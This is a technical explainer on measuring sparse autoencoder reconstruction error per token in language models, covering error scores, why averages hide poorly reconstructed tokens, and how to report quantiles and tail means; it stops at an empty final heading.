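# The Distribution of Sparse Autoencoder Reconstruction Error Across Tokens

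## What a sparse autoencoder reconstructs and what its average error leaves out

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a vector of numbers called an activation, which later layers use to predict the next token. In models with two to nine billion parameters, the size that much of the research uses, this vector has a few thousand entries, and a single entry seldom corresponds to anything a person could name.

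A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train on the activations of a language model, which is much more complex. It reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction matches a feature, a property that the language model represents, such as the language of a passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the method back to decades of work on sparse coding and dates its first use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

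### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for the activation at one token, a vector of $d$ numbers. The SAE has $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $d$. In the form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

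The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the activation and computes a score for every latent. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero, leaving the code $z$, a list of $m$ numbers of which perhaps fifty are nonzero. Each latent has a decoder direction, which is one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results and adds the offset back. The set of decoder directions is called the dictionary, and it can be very large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

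The output $\hat{x}$ is only an approximation. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the error vector at that token, and its size is the per-token error. Training tries to make it small while keeping the code sparse, with a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where $S$ penalises codes that use many latents and $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction the training will give up for sparsity. (Many recipes add another term to revive latents that have stopped firing.) The two aims conflict. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, note that for a given training method and dictionary size a sparser code typically costs accuracy.

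SAE designs differ mainly in $\sigma$, the rule that picks the active latents:

- ReLU keeps every latent with a positive score, and relies on a penalty on the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm) to hold most scores at or below zero.
- TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores at each token and zeroes the rest, which makes the penalty unnecessary.
- BatchTopK pools the scores of a batch of $n$ tokens and keeps the highest $n \times k$ of them, whichever tokens they fall on.
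- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any score below it.

The choice determines how many latents each token gets. TopK gives every token the same number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, removed that restriction and found that tokens had anywhere from one to more than 80 active latents. The cluster at the low end came from the beginning-of-sequence token, which carries almost no information. They conclude that a fixed number is too rigid. If so, a TopK dictionary probably leaves out some information at the tokens that need the most latents, though their histogram shows only latent counts, not the error at those tokens.

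### The usual scores

The plainest measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of $\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2$ over a set of $N$ tokens. Its raw value depends on how long the activations happen to be, so most papers divide it by a baseline. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0. An SAE that ignored its input and always returned the mean activation would have an FVU of 1. "Variance explained" is one minus this number, and the "normalised MSE" of Gao and colleagues, who divide by the error of always predicting the mean, follows the same idea. The companion measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token.

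A small error could still fall on something the model needs, so researchers also run the language model with $\hat{x}$ spliced in where $x$ was and look at its predictions. The yardstick is cross-entropy loss, the average over tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it in their benchmark suite for SAEs, is

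$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $H_0$ the loss with the activation replaced by zeros. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) spells out the two ends of the scale: an SAE that always outputs zeros recovers 0% and a perfect one recovers 100%.

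This score makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the activation damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Partly for this reason, some later work reports the raw increase in loss instead. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses that increase as its main measure of fidelity and FVU as its second.

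To compare two kinds of SAE, researchers train several of each at different levels of sparsity and plot average error or added loss against L0. The design with the lower curve is better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed each point on their curves from 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding the special tokens that pad or delimit a sequence. Each point therefore averages over about two million tokens, and the plot doesn't show the error on individual tokens, even though one in a thousand would be about two thousand tokens.

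Karvonen and colleagues call the curve necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE, and Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. The curve remains in use because the alternatives are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four deliberately different SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and tracked the benchmark's scores across 28 checkpoints of each. MSE separated the four more cleanly and steadily than any other metric. On a second set of closely related SAEs, only seven of 34 metrics distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured reconstruction.

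So there are good reasons to use average error to rank whole dictionaries, but we can infer little from the ranking about the error on any particular token. The wider literature is not much help either. Barez and colleagues discuss the failures of SAEs under headings that concern the latents (dead features, duplication, absorption and splitting, and instability across training runs), and none of these is about how error is spread over tokens.

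### One token in a thousand

Take an invented dictionary. At 99.9% of tokens its relative error, the squared error divided by the activation's squared distance from the mean, is 0.10. At the remaining 0.1% it is 0.90, which is barely better than returning the mean activation. The average is

$$0.999 \times 0.10 + 0.001 \times 0.90 = 0.1008.$$

A dictionary with an error of 0.10 at every token would have an average error of 0.1000. Repairing all the bad tokens therefore improves the average by less than one per cent, which would be hard to see on a plot.

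The problem is worse when the average is used to choose between designs. Suppose a second dictionary has a relative error of 0.099 at ordinary tokens and 1.00 at the rare ones, where it has learned nothing useful. Its average is 0.0999, so it beats the first dictionary on the standard comparison even though it is worse at the rare tokens, where the first was already failing.

Splicing has the same problem, since cross-entropy loss is also a mean over tokens. Suppose the reconstruction changes the model's predictions at only one token in a thousand, where it divides the probability of the correct next token by 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the average loss rises by about 0.003.

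These figures are arithmetic and describe no real SAE. There is a measured case of the same dilution, but it runs over directions instead of tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few enormous activation values stretch almost all the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the overall score splits into

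$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds about 99.9% of the variance, and the SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly. They therefore explain 99.96% of the total variance while leaving 33.0% of the variance in all the other directions unexplained. The total figure understates the error in those other directions by a factor of about 890. The formula behind 0.1008 is the same, except that the common tokens take the place of the dominant direction and the weights are shares of tokens instead of shares of variance.

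Splitting the tokens into groups can reveal an equally large gap. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) compares two kinds of SAE that each explain about 0.77 of the variance overall, although the standard kind scores −184 on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. The size of that score may depend on the denominator used for normalisation, but the two kinds clearly differ across tokens despite their equal average.

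### Quantiles and the two meanings of "heavy tail"

A quantile is the error value at or below which a stated share of tokens falls. The median is the 50% quantile, and one token in a thousand has an error above the 99.9% quantile. The tail is the set of tokens whose error lies above some stated high quantile. In the invented dictionary, the median, the 99% quantile and the 99.9% quantile are all 0.10, and the value jumps to 0.90 only beyond that point. A single quantile set slightly too low can therefore miss a group of poorly reconstructed tokens as completely as the mean does, which is one reason to report several quantiles and the mean error over the tail.

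People often say that a distribution like this has a heavy tail. Loosely, this means that a few tokens have much larger errors than the rest, but in statistics it describes how quickly large values become rare. Let $P(E > t)$ be the share of tokens whose error $E$ exceeds $t$. The tail is heavy in the strict sense if $e^{\lambda t} P(E > t)$ is unbounded for every positive $\lambda$, meaning that the share shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Each fixed increase in $t$ removes the same fraction of the remaining tokens when the tail is exponential, whereas with a tail such as $P(E > t) = t^{-2}$ it removes a smaller fraction each time, so large errors become rare more slowly.

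The invented dictionary has a heavy tail only in the loose sense, because none of its errors exceeds 0.90 and a quantity with an upper bound cannot have a strictly heavy tail. Real relative errors have no upper bound (a reconstruction that overshoots badly can score well above 1), so they could have a strictly heavy tail. Finding out whether they do would take a careful fit to very large samples of extreme tokens, and published figures are scarce even for ordinary high quantiles. From here on, "heavy tail" has only the loose sense, which is also the one that matters to someone who wants to know whether a dictionary fails badly at a few tokens.

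### Three claims that need separate evidence

The usual worry about average error is that SAEs fail on rare inputs, and that rare inputs are where dangerous behaviour goes unnoticed. This worry combines three claims, and any of them could be false even if the other two are true.

An average can hide very uneven per-token error. Engels and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of this unevenness. They took pairs of SAEs of different sizes, trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active latents per token, and tested how well the smaller SAE's squared error, multiplied by a single constant, predicts the larger SAE's squared error at the same token. The prediction is good, but it gets worse as the difference in size grows. Larger SAEs mostly do badly in the same contexts as smaller ones, so the variation between tokens isn't just noise from one training run. The test shows that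 some tokens are reliably harder to reconstruct, but it doesn't measure how much harder the worst thousandth are. The errors also aren't divided by the length of the activation vector, so some of the agreement could come from long activations leaving large errors in both SAEs.

The shape of the error distribution cannot establish that the badly reconstructed tokens come from rare inputs. The upper tail might consist of unusual languages and odd file formats, or of common tokens whose activations have very large norms or that sit in complicated sentences. Rare inputs might also be reconstructed well if they are built from features that are common elsewhere. Settling the question requires identifying the tokens in the tail and counting how often tokens of their kind occur in the training data.

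The last claim is that these errors matter for finding rare behaviour, but a large error is neither necessary nor sufficient for a dictionary to miss such behaviour. Suppose an auditor is looking for a feature that accounts for 1% of an activation's squared distance from the mean and is orthogonal to the rest. A dictionary with no latent for this feature adds 0.01 to the relative error at that token, say from 0.10 to 0.11, which would not put the token in the tail of the error distribution. Conversely, a token with an error of 0.90 may still activate the latent the auditor is watching, with the whole error lying in directions unrelated to the behaviour.

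## Choosing an error score for each token

To describe how error is spread over tokens, we need one number for each token. The main candidates are the squared error, the squared error relative to the length of the activation, and the change in the model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The worst tokens under one score are often not the worst under another, so the choice of score partly determines which tokens are in the tail of the distribution.

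### Squared error and relative error

The squared error at token $t$ is

$$s_t = \|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2 .$$

Squared error is the reconstruction term of the training loss, so it shows the tokens where better reconstruction could lower the loss most. Its scale depends on the model and the layer, and an activation with a large norm can have a large squared error even when the error is very small relative to the activation.

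Written as a formula, the relative error from the previous section is

$$r_t = \frac{\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2^2}{\|x_t - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

This score measures how much of the token's difference from the mean activation the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If a token scores above 1, the mean activation would have been a better guess than the reconstruction.

Take three invented tokens, with squared lengths measured from the mean:

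| Token | Squared length | Squared error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| B | 10,000 | 500 | 0.05 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |

B has by far the largest squared error of the three tokens but the smallest relative error. C has the largest relative error. Someone collecting the worst tokens for inspection would therefore pick B if they used squared error and C if they used relative error.

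The averages differ too. The total squared error divided by the total squared length is 540/10,150, or 0.053, while the mean of the three relative errors is 0.25. FVU is the ratio of totals, which is the same thing as an average of relative errors weighted by squared length:

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_t w_t\, r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\|x_t - \bar{x}\|_2^2}{\sum_u \|x_u - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

Token B has 98.5% of the weight here. If the dictionary missed C completely, with a squared error of 50, the FVU would rise only from 0.053 to 0.055, while the mean of the relative errors would rise from 0.25 to 0.38. A dictionary can therefore have a low FVU and still reconstruct short activations terribly, even if they are common.

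Published definitions vary in ways that matter for individual tokens. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives a per-token formula under the name "normalised MSE", but it is a ratio of lengths, not of squared lengths:

$$\frac{\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|_2}{\|x_t\|_2}.$$

Taking a square root keeps the tokens in the same order but changes their scores (C would score 0.77 instead of 0.60), so thresholds and averages change too. The different denominator matters more, because it measures length from zero instead of from the mean. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 10,000 but a squared distance of only 100 from the mean, because all activations in that layer share a large offset. A squared error of 10 is then 0.1% of the squared length but 10% of the squared distance from the mean. The first percentage makes the dictionary look nearly perfect because it reproduces the shared offset, which carries no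 information about this token.

Gao and colleagues calculate "normalised MSE" differently. Before training, they subtract the mean of each activation's entries from that activation and scale the result to length one. This gives short and long activations equal weight, so their score is closer to a mean of relative errors than to the FVU of the original activations. Because the definition varies, two papers can report the same "normalised MSE" for dictionaries of quite different quality.

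Relative error can be misleading for activations very close to the mean. Their denominator is tiny, so a negligible error can produce a score of 2 or 20. Recording the squared error and the squared length alongside the ratio helps show whether an apparent tail of bad reconstructions consists mostly of these activations.

It also fails when one direction dominates the variance, as in Qwen-2.5-7B. Relative error can then be tiny at a token whose content the dictionary has largely lost. The remedy of Delisle and Tan is to remove the dominant direction $v_1$ from both the error and the activation before dividing. They do this for totals over a dataset, and the same step works at a single token:

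$$r_t^{\perp} = \frac{\|P_\perp (x_t - \hat{x}_t)\|_2^2}{\|P_\perp (x_t - \bar{x})\|_2^2}, \qquad P_\perp = I - v_1 v_1^{\mathsf T}.$$

How much this matters depends on the dictionary. In the released Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan find that the unexplained share outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total unexplained share, a far smaller gap than in Qwen.

### A quarter of tokens that scores −184

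Naihin and Stambler's −184 is the most extreme published variance-explained score for a group of tokens, and it shows how strongly the denominator can affect the score. They trained a standard BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents, about 80 of them active per token, on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. They then sorted tokens into four equal groups by the length of the activation, measured from the SAE's learned offset. The fraction of variance explained is 0.738, 0.763 and 0.778 in the three shorter groups and −183.5 in the longest, against 0.770 overall. A reference SAE that other researchers trained independently scores −136 on the longest group, so the pattern isn't specific to one training run. Two variants of the SAE that pick latents mainly by direction instead of length score 0.33 and 0.25 on that group.

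The score for a group $q$ is

$$1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_q}{\text{Var}_q},$$

where $\text{Var}_q$ is the average squared distance of the group's activations from the group's own mean. Long activations may all point in much the same direction, in which case they sit close to one another and far from everything else. $\text{Var}_q$ is then small, and an error that is moderate on the scale of the whole dataset becomes enormous when divided by it.

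An invented example reproduces the published numbers. Suppose the variance is 1,000 over all tokens and 4.8 within the longest quarter, and the mean squared error is 890 in that quarter and 10 in each of the others. The variance explained within the longest quarter is then $1 - 890/4.8$, or about −184. The mean squared error over all tokens is $(890 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 230$, so the overall variance explained is 0.770. Relative error instead divides by the squared distance from the overall mean. That squared distance must average at least 1,000 in the longest quarter, so the quarter's total error divided by its total squared distance is at most 0.89. This is high, but far below the ratio of about 185 that we get by dividing by the variance within the quarter.

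This is essentially the explanation that Naihin and Stambler give in a footnote, but it doesn't fit everything they report. They also report that reconstructions in the longest quarter are 9.5 times as long as the input. The error vector is then at least 8.5 times as long as the activation, so the squared error is at least 72 times the squared length. If a quarter of all tokens had errors that large, the overall FVU would be at least about 18, but it is 0.23. The three figures therefore can't all come from the same tokens pooled in the same way. One guess is that one evaluation included special tokens with huge activations and another left them out. The direct comparison between SAEs on the same quarter still shows that the standard kind handles long activations much worse, but the size of the number may be unreliable.

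The figure is an average over a quarter of tokens, 250 times as many as one in a thousand, so it does not measure a rare tail. It could reflect moderate failure at all of those tokens or extreme failure at a few. Activation length is also different from error, and the tokens with the worst relative error might have short activations.

### The change in the model's predictions

Both of the scores above treat the activation as a vector to copy. Splicing asks instead whether the model still behaves the same. Let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution with the reconstruction in place. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

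$$D_t = \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the predictions are identical and has no upper limit.

The change in cross-entropy loss is a cheaper substitute. If $y_t$ is the token that actually came next, the added loss is

$$\Delta_t = \log p_t(y_t) - \log q_t(y_t).$$

The added loss is fine as an average over a dataset but a poor choice for single tokens, because it depends only on the probability of the word that comes next. Suppose the model gives three candidate words the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and after splicing gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. If the first word comes next, the added loss is zero even though the most likely word has changed. The KL divergence between the two distributions is about 1.17. The added loss can also be negative, when the reconstruction raises the probability of the correct word.

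The KL divergence $D_t$ is the expected value of $\Delta_t$ when the next token is drawn from $p_t$. It therefore measures the added loss without the noise that comes from which token happened to appear next, which is what we want when scoring tokens one at a time. *Gemma Scope* broke the added loss down by position in the sequence, but the results were too noisy to measure the effect of position robustly, even after averaging over many sequences.

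*Tokenized SAEs* divides the added loss by the clean loss. This formula is also unsuitable for single tokens, because when the model is nearly certain of the correct token, the clean loss is close to zero and a trivial change in loss gives a huge score.

### Why the size of an error and its effect can differ

A model does not respond equally to errors in all directions. For a small error vector $e_t = x_t - \hat{x}_t$ at a single token, the effect on the prediction there is approximately

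$$D_t \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_t^{\mathsf T} F_t\, e_t,$$

where $F_t$ is a matrix (the Fisher information) that describes how sensitive the prediction is to each direction of the activation. Squared error amounts to assuming that $F_t$ is the same in every direction. If the model is a hundred times as sensitive along one direction as along another, two errors of equal length can differ a hundredfold in their effect.

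One direction in which error matters little is that of the activation itself, since error there changes only the activation's length. Many models rescale each activation to a standard length before the next computation uses it. Naihin and Stambler tested the effect of length in Qwen3-8B, without any SAE, by swapping either the directions or the lengths of activations between random pairs of tokens. At layer 18, swapping directions changed predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths, measured by KL. A reconstruction that points the right way but is too long therefore has a large squared error but may do little harm. (It does some harm because later layers add their outputs to the same vector, and these additions count for less if the vector is too long.) This probably helps explain why Naihin and Stambler's standard and direction-based SAEs get almost identical scores after splicing,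 even though they differ greatly on long activations. The scores are 0.984 to 0.985, on a scale where 1 means unchanged predictions. However, these scores are also averages.

The first position in a sequence shows the opposite mismatch. Gao and colleagues found that activations there have more than ten times the norm of those elsewhere in some layers, and that their SAEs reconstruct them with very low normalised error. A ranking by normalised error would therefore put these tokens among the best in the dataset, but the downstream loss and KL after splicing in those layers were significantly worse at the first position than at others.

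The dominant-direction problem suggests how this could happen. An activation ten times as long as usual has a hundred times the squared length, so a relative error of 0.01 is as large in absolute terms as an entire ordinary activation. If the SAE reproduces the one huge component well and the error falls on everything else, the rest of the activation could be lost while the relative error stays low. This explanation is an inference from the lengths, and the finding may not hold for every model. In the SAEs of *Gemma Scope*, reconstruction loss also starts close to zero over the first few tokens, but the added loss seems slightly lower there too, although the data are noisy.

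An error's size and effect can also differ because of how the SAE was trained. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) notes that they typically combine a high squared error with a low KL. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened the error vectors of such SAEs step by step at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The KL stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, the average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82. The quadratic formula above evidently fails for errors this large, so the effect of a badly reconstructed token can't be extrapolated from the effects of small errors.

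In a 2024 experiment by Wes Gurnee on GPT-2 small, ordinary SAEs seemed to make errors that were worse than their size would suggest. At each token he replaced the activation with its SAE reconstruction, and separately with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream (the running sum to which each layer adds its output), the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by average KL divergence.

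Unusually, Gurnee also plotted the distribution of KL over tokens for each layer and gave the 99.9% quantile. The whole distribution had shifted upwards, so the higher average was not caused by a few outliers. The gap varied a lot between tokens, however. For each token he tested, he compared the SAE's error with 500 random errors. Many SAE errors damaged predictions about as much as a typical random error, and many did far more damage. This is direct evidence about the tail of the effect on predictions, but it doesn't include quantiles for the relative error, which has a different distribution.

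The objection was that Gurnee's random errors spread their length evenly over all directions, while real activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Much of each random error therefore falls in directions that the model may scarcely use. Lee and Heimersheim reran the comparison with two fairer baselines. One takes the difference between two random vectors that share the mean and covariance of real activations, and the other takes the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data. Errors in these directions did much more damage than evenly spread ones, and generally came close to doing as much as the SAE's own errors. At layer 6 the gap almost disappeared for SAEs at various levels of sparsity.

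So we can't say that the gap has disappeared. Lee and Heimersheim report considerable variation between layers, which they don't explain. They also compare only the mean KL over about two million tokens, and acknowledge that the mean may oversimplify, so their result doesn't settle whether SAE errors have a longer tail than the fairer baselines. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the idea that direction matters by finding that GPT-2 responds more when an activation is pushed towards another that the model itself produced than when it is pushed in a random direction. It also finds that real activations are surrounded by a plateau within which small changes barely affect the output, and that artificial activations built from SAE latents lack this plateau.

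A high KL at a token shows that the reconstruction harmed the prediction, but not that the SAE made an unusual kind of error. To show that the error is unusual, one would have to compare its KL with the KL from a realistic random error of the same size at the same token.

### A pair of scores and the rules to settle first

The most useful pair is the relative error $r_t$ and the KL divergence $D_t$, computed on the same tokens. Relative error detects information that the dictionary has lost even if it doesn't affect the model's next-word prediction, which matters to an auditor who plans to read the latents. KL divergence detects small errors in directions to which the model's output is sensitive. A token can be in the tail of one and not the other, so the two should not be combined into a single score. The squared error and squared length take almost no extra space to store alongside them.

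Several choices can change the tail of the error distribution more than the choice of SAE does, and evaluators should make them before looking at any results.

**Special tokens and padding.** Padding should be excluded because it is not text. Results for the first position should be reported separately. First positions make up about 0.1% of tokens in sequences of 1,024 tokens, so if they score badly on KL, they could fill the entire top thousandth. In sequences of 128 tokens, their share is 0.8%. Excluding them does not always remove dominant directions. Delisle and Tan found that excluding the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

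**Centring.** The mean $\bar{x}$ should be computed once, from a fixed sample of ordinary text with the same exclusions, and used for every dictionary and token group. Recomputing it within a group brings back the −184 problem. If an SAE works on rescaled activations, its output has to be converted back to the original scale before scoring. Where one direction holds most of the variance, $r_t^{\perp}$ should be reported with $r_t$. Any minimum value for the denominator also has to be fixed in advance.

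**Splicing one token or all of them.** If we splice in reconstructions at every position, the KL at token $t$ reflects the errors at all earlier positions as well as its own, because attention layers carry information forward. A token with a perfect reconstruction could still score badly. Splicing only at $t$ isolates the effect of that token's error, but we then need to check the KL at later positions too, since the error may affect predictions only when later tokens attend to $t$. Gurnee spliced only at position 32 across 16,000 contexts and tracked the KL over the tokens that followed. The KL gap between the reconstruction errors and his random errors persisted, so accumulated errors across positions could not fully explain it.

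Splicing everywhere scores a whole sequence in one run, whereas splicing one token at a time takes 1,024 runs for a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sensible compromise is to splice everywhere for the full sample, then repeat the measurement one token at a time for the tokens with the highest relative error, those with the highest KL, and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to tell whether the tokens in the tail do more damage than ordinary ones.

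## Reporting quantiles, tail means and worst tokens

After computing each token's relative error and KL divergence, an evaluator can sort the tokens by either measure to describe its whole distribution. It is harder to judge how far to trust the result, because even in a large sample, the top 0.1% of tokens may come from only a few documents.

### The procedure

1. Choose a corpus and draw documents from it at random. Record the number of documents and how many tokens each one supplies.
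2. Run the model and the SAE. For every token, store its document, its position, the squared error, the squared distance from the mean, the number of active latents and the KL divergence.
3. Apply the exclusions chosen beforehand and sort the remaining tokens by relative error.
4. Read off the median and the 90%, 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% quantiles. For the tail above each of the last four, compute the tail mean and the tail's share of total error.
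5. Resample whole documents to get an interval for each figure.
6. Print the worst tokens with the text around them.
7. Sort again by KL divergence and repeat steps 4 to 6.

Write the sorted relative errors as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(N)}$. The tail at level $p$ consists of the worst $k = (1-p)N$ tokens, and its mean is

$$T_p = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N} r_{(i)}.$$

Its share of total error is $k\,T_p$ divided by the sum of all $N$ relative errors. (The same tokens' share of total squared error is also worth giving, since it shows how much they contribute to the FVU.)

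The table below uses invented figures to show what the result might look like for one dictionary. The sample is 5,000 documents of 200 tokens each, and the mean relative error is 0.120.

| Level | Tokens above | Relative error at that level (95% interval) | Tail mean | Share of total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 500,000 | 0.100 (0.099–0.101) | | |
| 90% | 100,000 | 0.190 (0.188–0.192) | 0.27 | 22% |
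| 99% | 10,000 | 0.360 (0.353–0.367) | 0.51 | 4.3% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.70 (0.66–0.74) | 0.96 | 0.80% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1.3 (1.1–1.6) | 1.7 | 0.14% |

At one token in ten thousand, this dictionary does worse than the mean activation would, though its average gives no hint of that.

The tail mean averages the errors beyond a quantile. In the first section's two-value dictionary (0.90 at one token in a thousand, 0.10 at the rest), the 99% quantile misses the bad tokens, but the mean over the worst 1% is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90 = 0.18$, which reveals a problem. However, a single extreme token can distort the tail mean. A token very close to the mean activation could have a relative error of 200, and if it is one of 100 tokens in the tail, it adds about 2 to the tail mean. The table therefore needs columns for both the quantile and the tail mean.

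Printing the worst tokens shows what the failures are. Each entry should give the token, its error scores, the squared length of its activation, and perhaps fifty tokens of preceding text. Later text isn't needed, because it can't affect the activation in a model that reads left to right. Allowing only one entry per document stops a single strange file from filling the list. It also helps to print a random sample from the worst 0.1% of tokens, since the fifty worst in a million may all be oddities with tiny denominators.

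### What SAE evaluations publish now

No SAE release or benchmark appears to publish such a table for reconstruction error. SAEBench's core metrics include L0, loss recovered and KL divergence, each a single number for the whole SAE (Karvonen et al.). *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) follows the same protocol and defines reconstruction error as the mean squared error over tokens. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets aside a billion tokens for evaluation, far more than any row of the table needs, and measures reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained. The closest published figure is the 99.9% quantile of KL from the GPT-2 small experiment in the previous section, but it measures damage to predictions rather than reconstruction error.

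The computation required can hardly be the reason. Karvonen and colleagues report that the core evaluation takes about nine minutes on one consumer graphics card for a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 16,000 latents. Any program that averages squared errors across tokens has already computed the error for each token. Storing four numbers for each of four million tokens would take about 65 megabytes.

### The survival plot and the Hill estimator

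The five quantiles in the table are points on the survival function $S(t)$, the share of tokens whose relative error is greater than $t$. The 99% quantile is at a height of 0.01 and the 99.9% quantile at 0.001. The curve is best drawn with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that each tenfold drop in the share of tokens takes up the same vertical space. In an ordinary histogram, the bars for the worst thousandth of tokens would be too short to see.

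An exponential tail makes the curve bend downwards more and more steeply, while a power-law tail, in which $S(t)$ is proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, makes it a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. The curve for the two-value dictionary would drop sharply at an error of 0.10, stay flat at a height of 0.001, then drop again at an error of 0.90. A flat stretch like this suggests that the bad tokens are a separate group, and not just the far end of ordinary variation. If the curves for two dictionaries cross, one dictionary is better at typical tokens and the other is better in the tail. The far right of a curve deserves little weight, since the last point is a single token.

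When the upper part looks straight, the Hill estimator measures its slope from the $k$ worst tokens:

$$\frac{1}{\hat\alpha} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_{(N-i+1)}}{r_{(N-k)}}.$$

To estimate $\alpha$, we divide each of the $k$ worst scores by the highest score outside that set, average the logarithms of these ratios and take the reciprocal. If the three worst scores are 0.77, 0.98 and 1.40 and the next highest is 0.70, the logarithms average 0.375, so $\hat\alpha$ is about 2.7. A real estimate needs hundreds of scores, because its standard error is roughly $\hat\alpha/\sqrt{k}$ even when the tokens are independent. A smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. In the invented table, the slope between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 3.5.

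The formula returns an estimate whether or not the errors follow a power law. An exponential distribution has no fixed $\alpha$, but the formula gives about 5.5 for the worst 1% of tokens and about 7.8 for the worst 0.1%. The estimate is more misleading for the two-value dictionary. If $k$ is exactly the number of bad tokens, every ratio is 9 and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.46. A power law with that index has an infinite mean, yet no error in this dictionary exceeds 0.90. If we halve $k$, every ratio becomes 1 and the estimate is infinite.

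A straight line can also appear when the tail consists mostly of tokens with tiny denominators, in which case the estimate describes the activations more than the dictionary. The estimate also depends on how the error is defined: *Tokenized SAEs* uses a score with a square root, which doubles $\alpha$.

The usual precaution is to plot $\hat\alpha$ against $k$ and report $\hat\alpha$ only if it stays level over a wide range of $k$. Most SAE evaluations probably don't need $\hat\alpha$, because quantiles and tail means measure how large the worst errors are without assuming a shape for the tail.

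### Why the maximum cannot compare dictionaries

The largest error in a sample is an unreliable measure of the worst case because it tends to rise as the sample grows. The largest error among $N$ independent tokens typically lies near the level that one token in $N$ exceeds. Under a power law with $\alpha = 3.5$, ten times as many tokens make the typical maximum about 1.9 times as large, so a dictionary tested on ten million tokens would look almost twice as bad as an identical one tested on a million.

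Comparing two dictionaries by their maximum errors is unreliable even when the sample sizes are equal. Under the same power law, if one dictionary were evaluated on two different samples of equal size, the two maxima would differ by a factor of at least 1.5 about 39% of the time. Scoring both dictionaries on the same tokens removes some of this noise, but the result still depends on one or two tokens. The maximum is useful for finding a token to read.

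### How many tokens, and from how many documents

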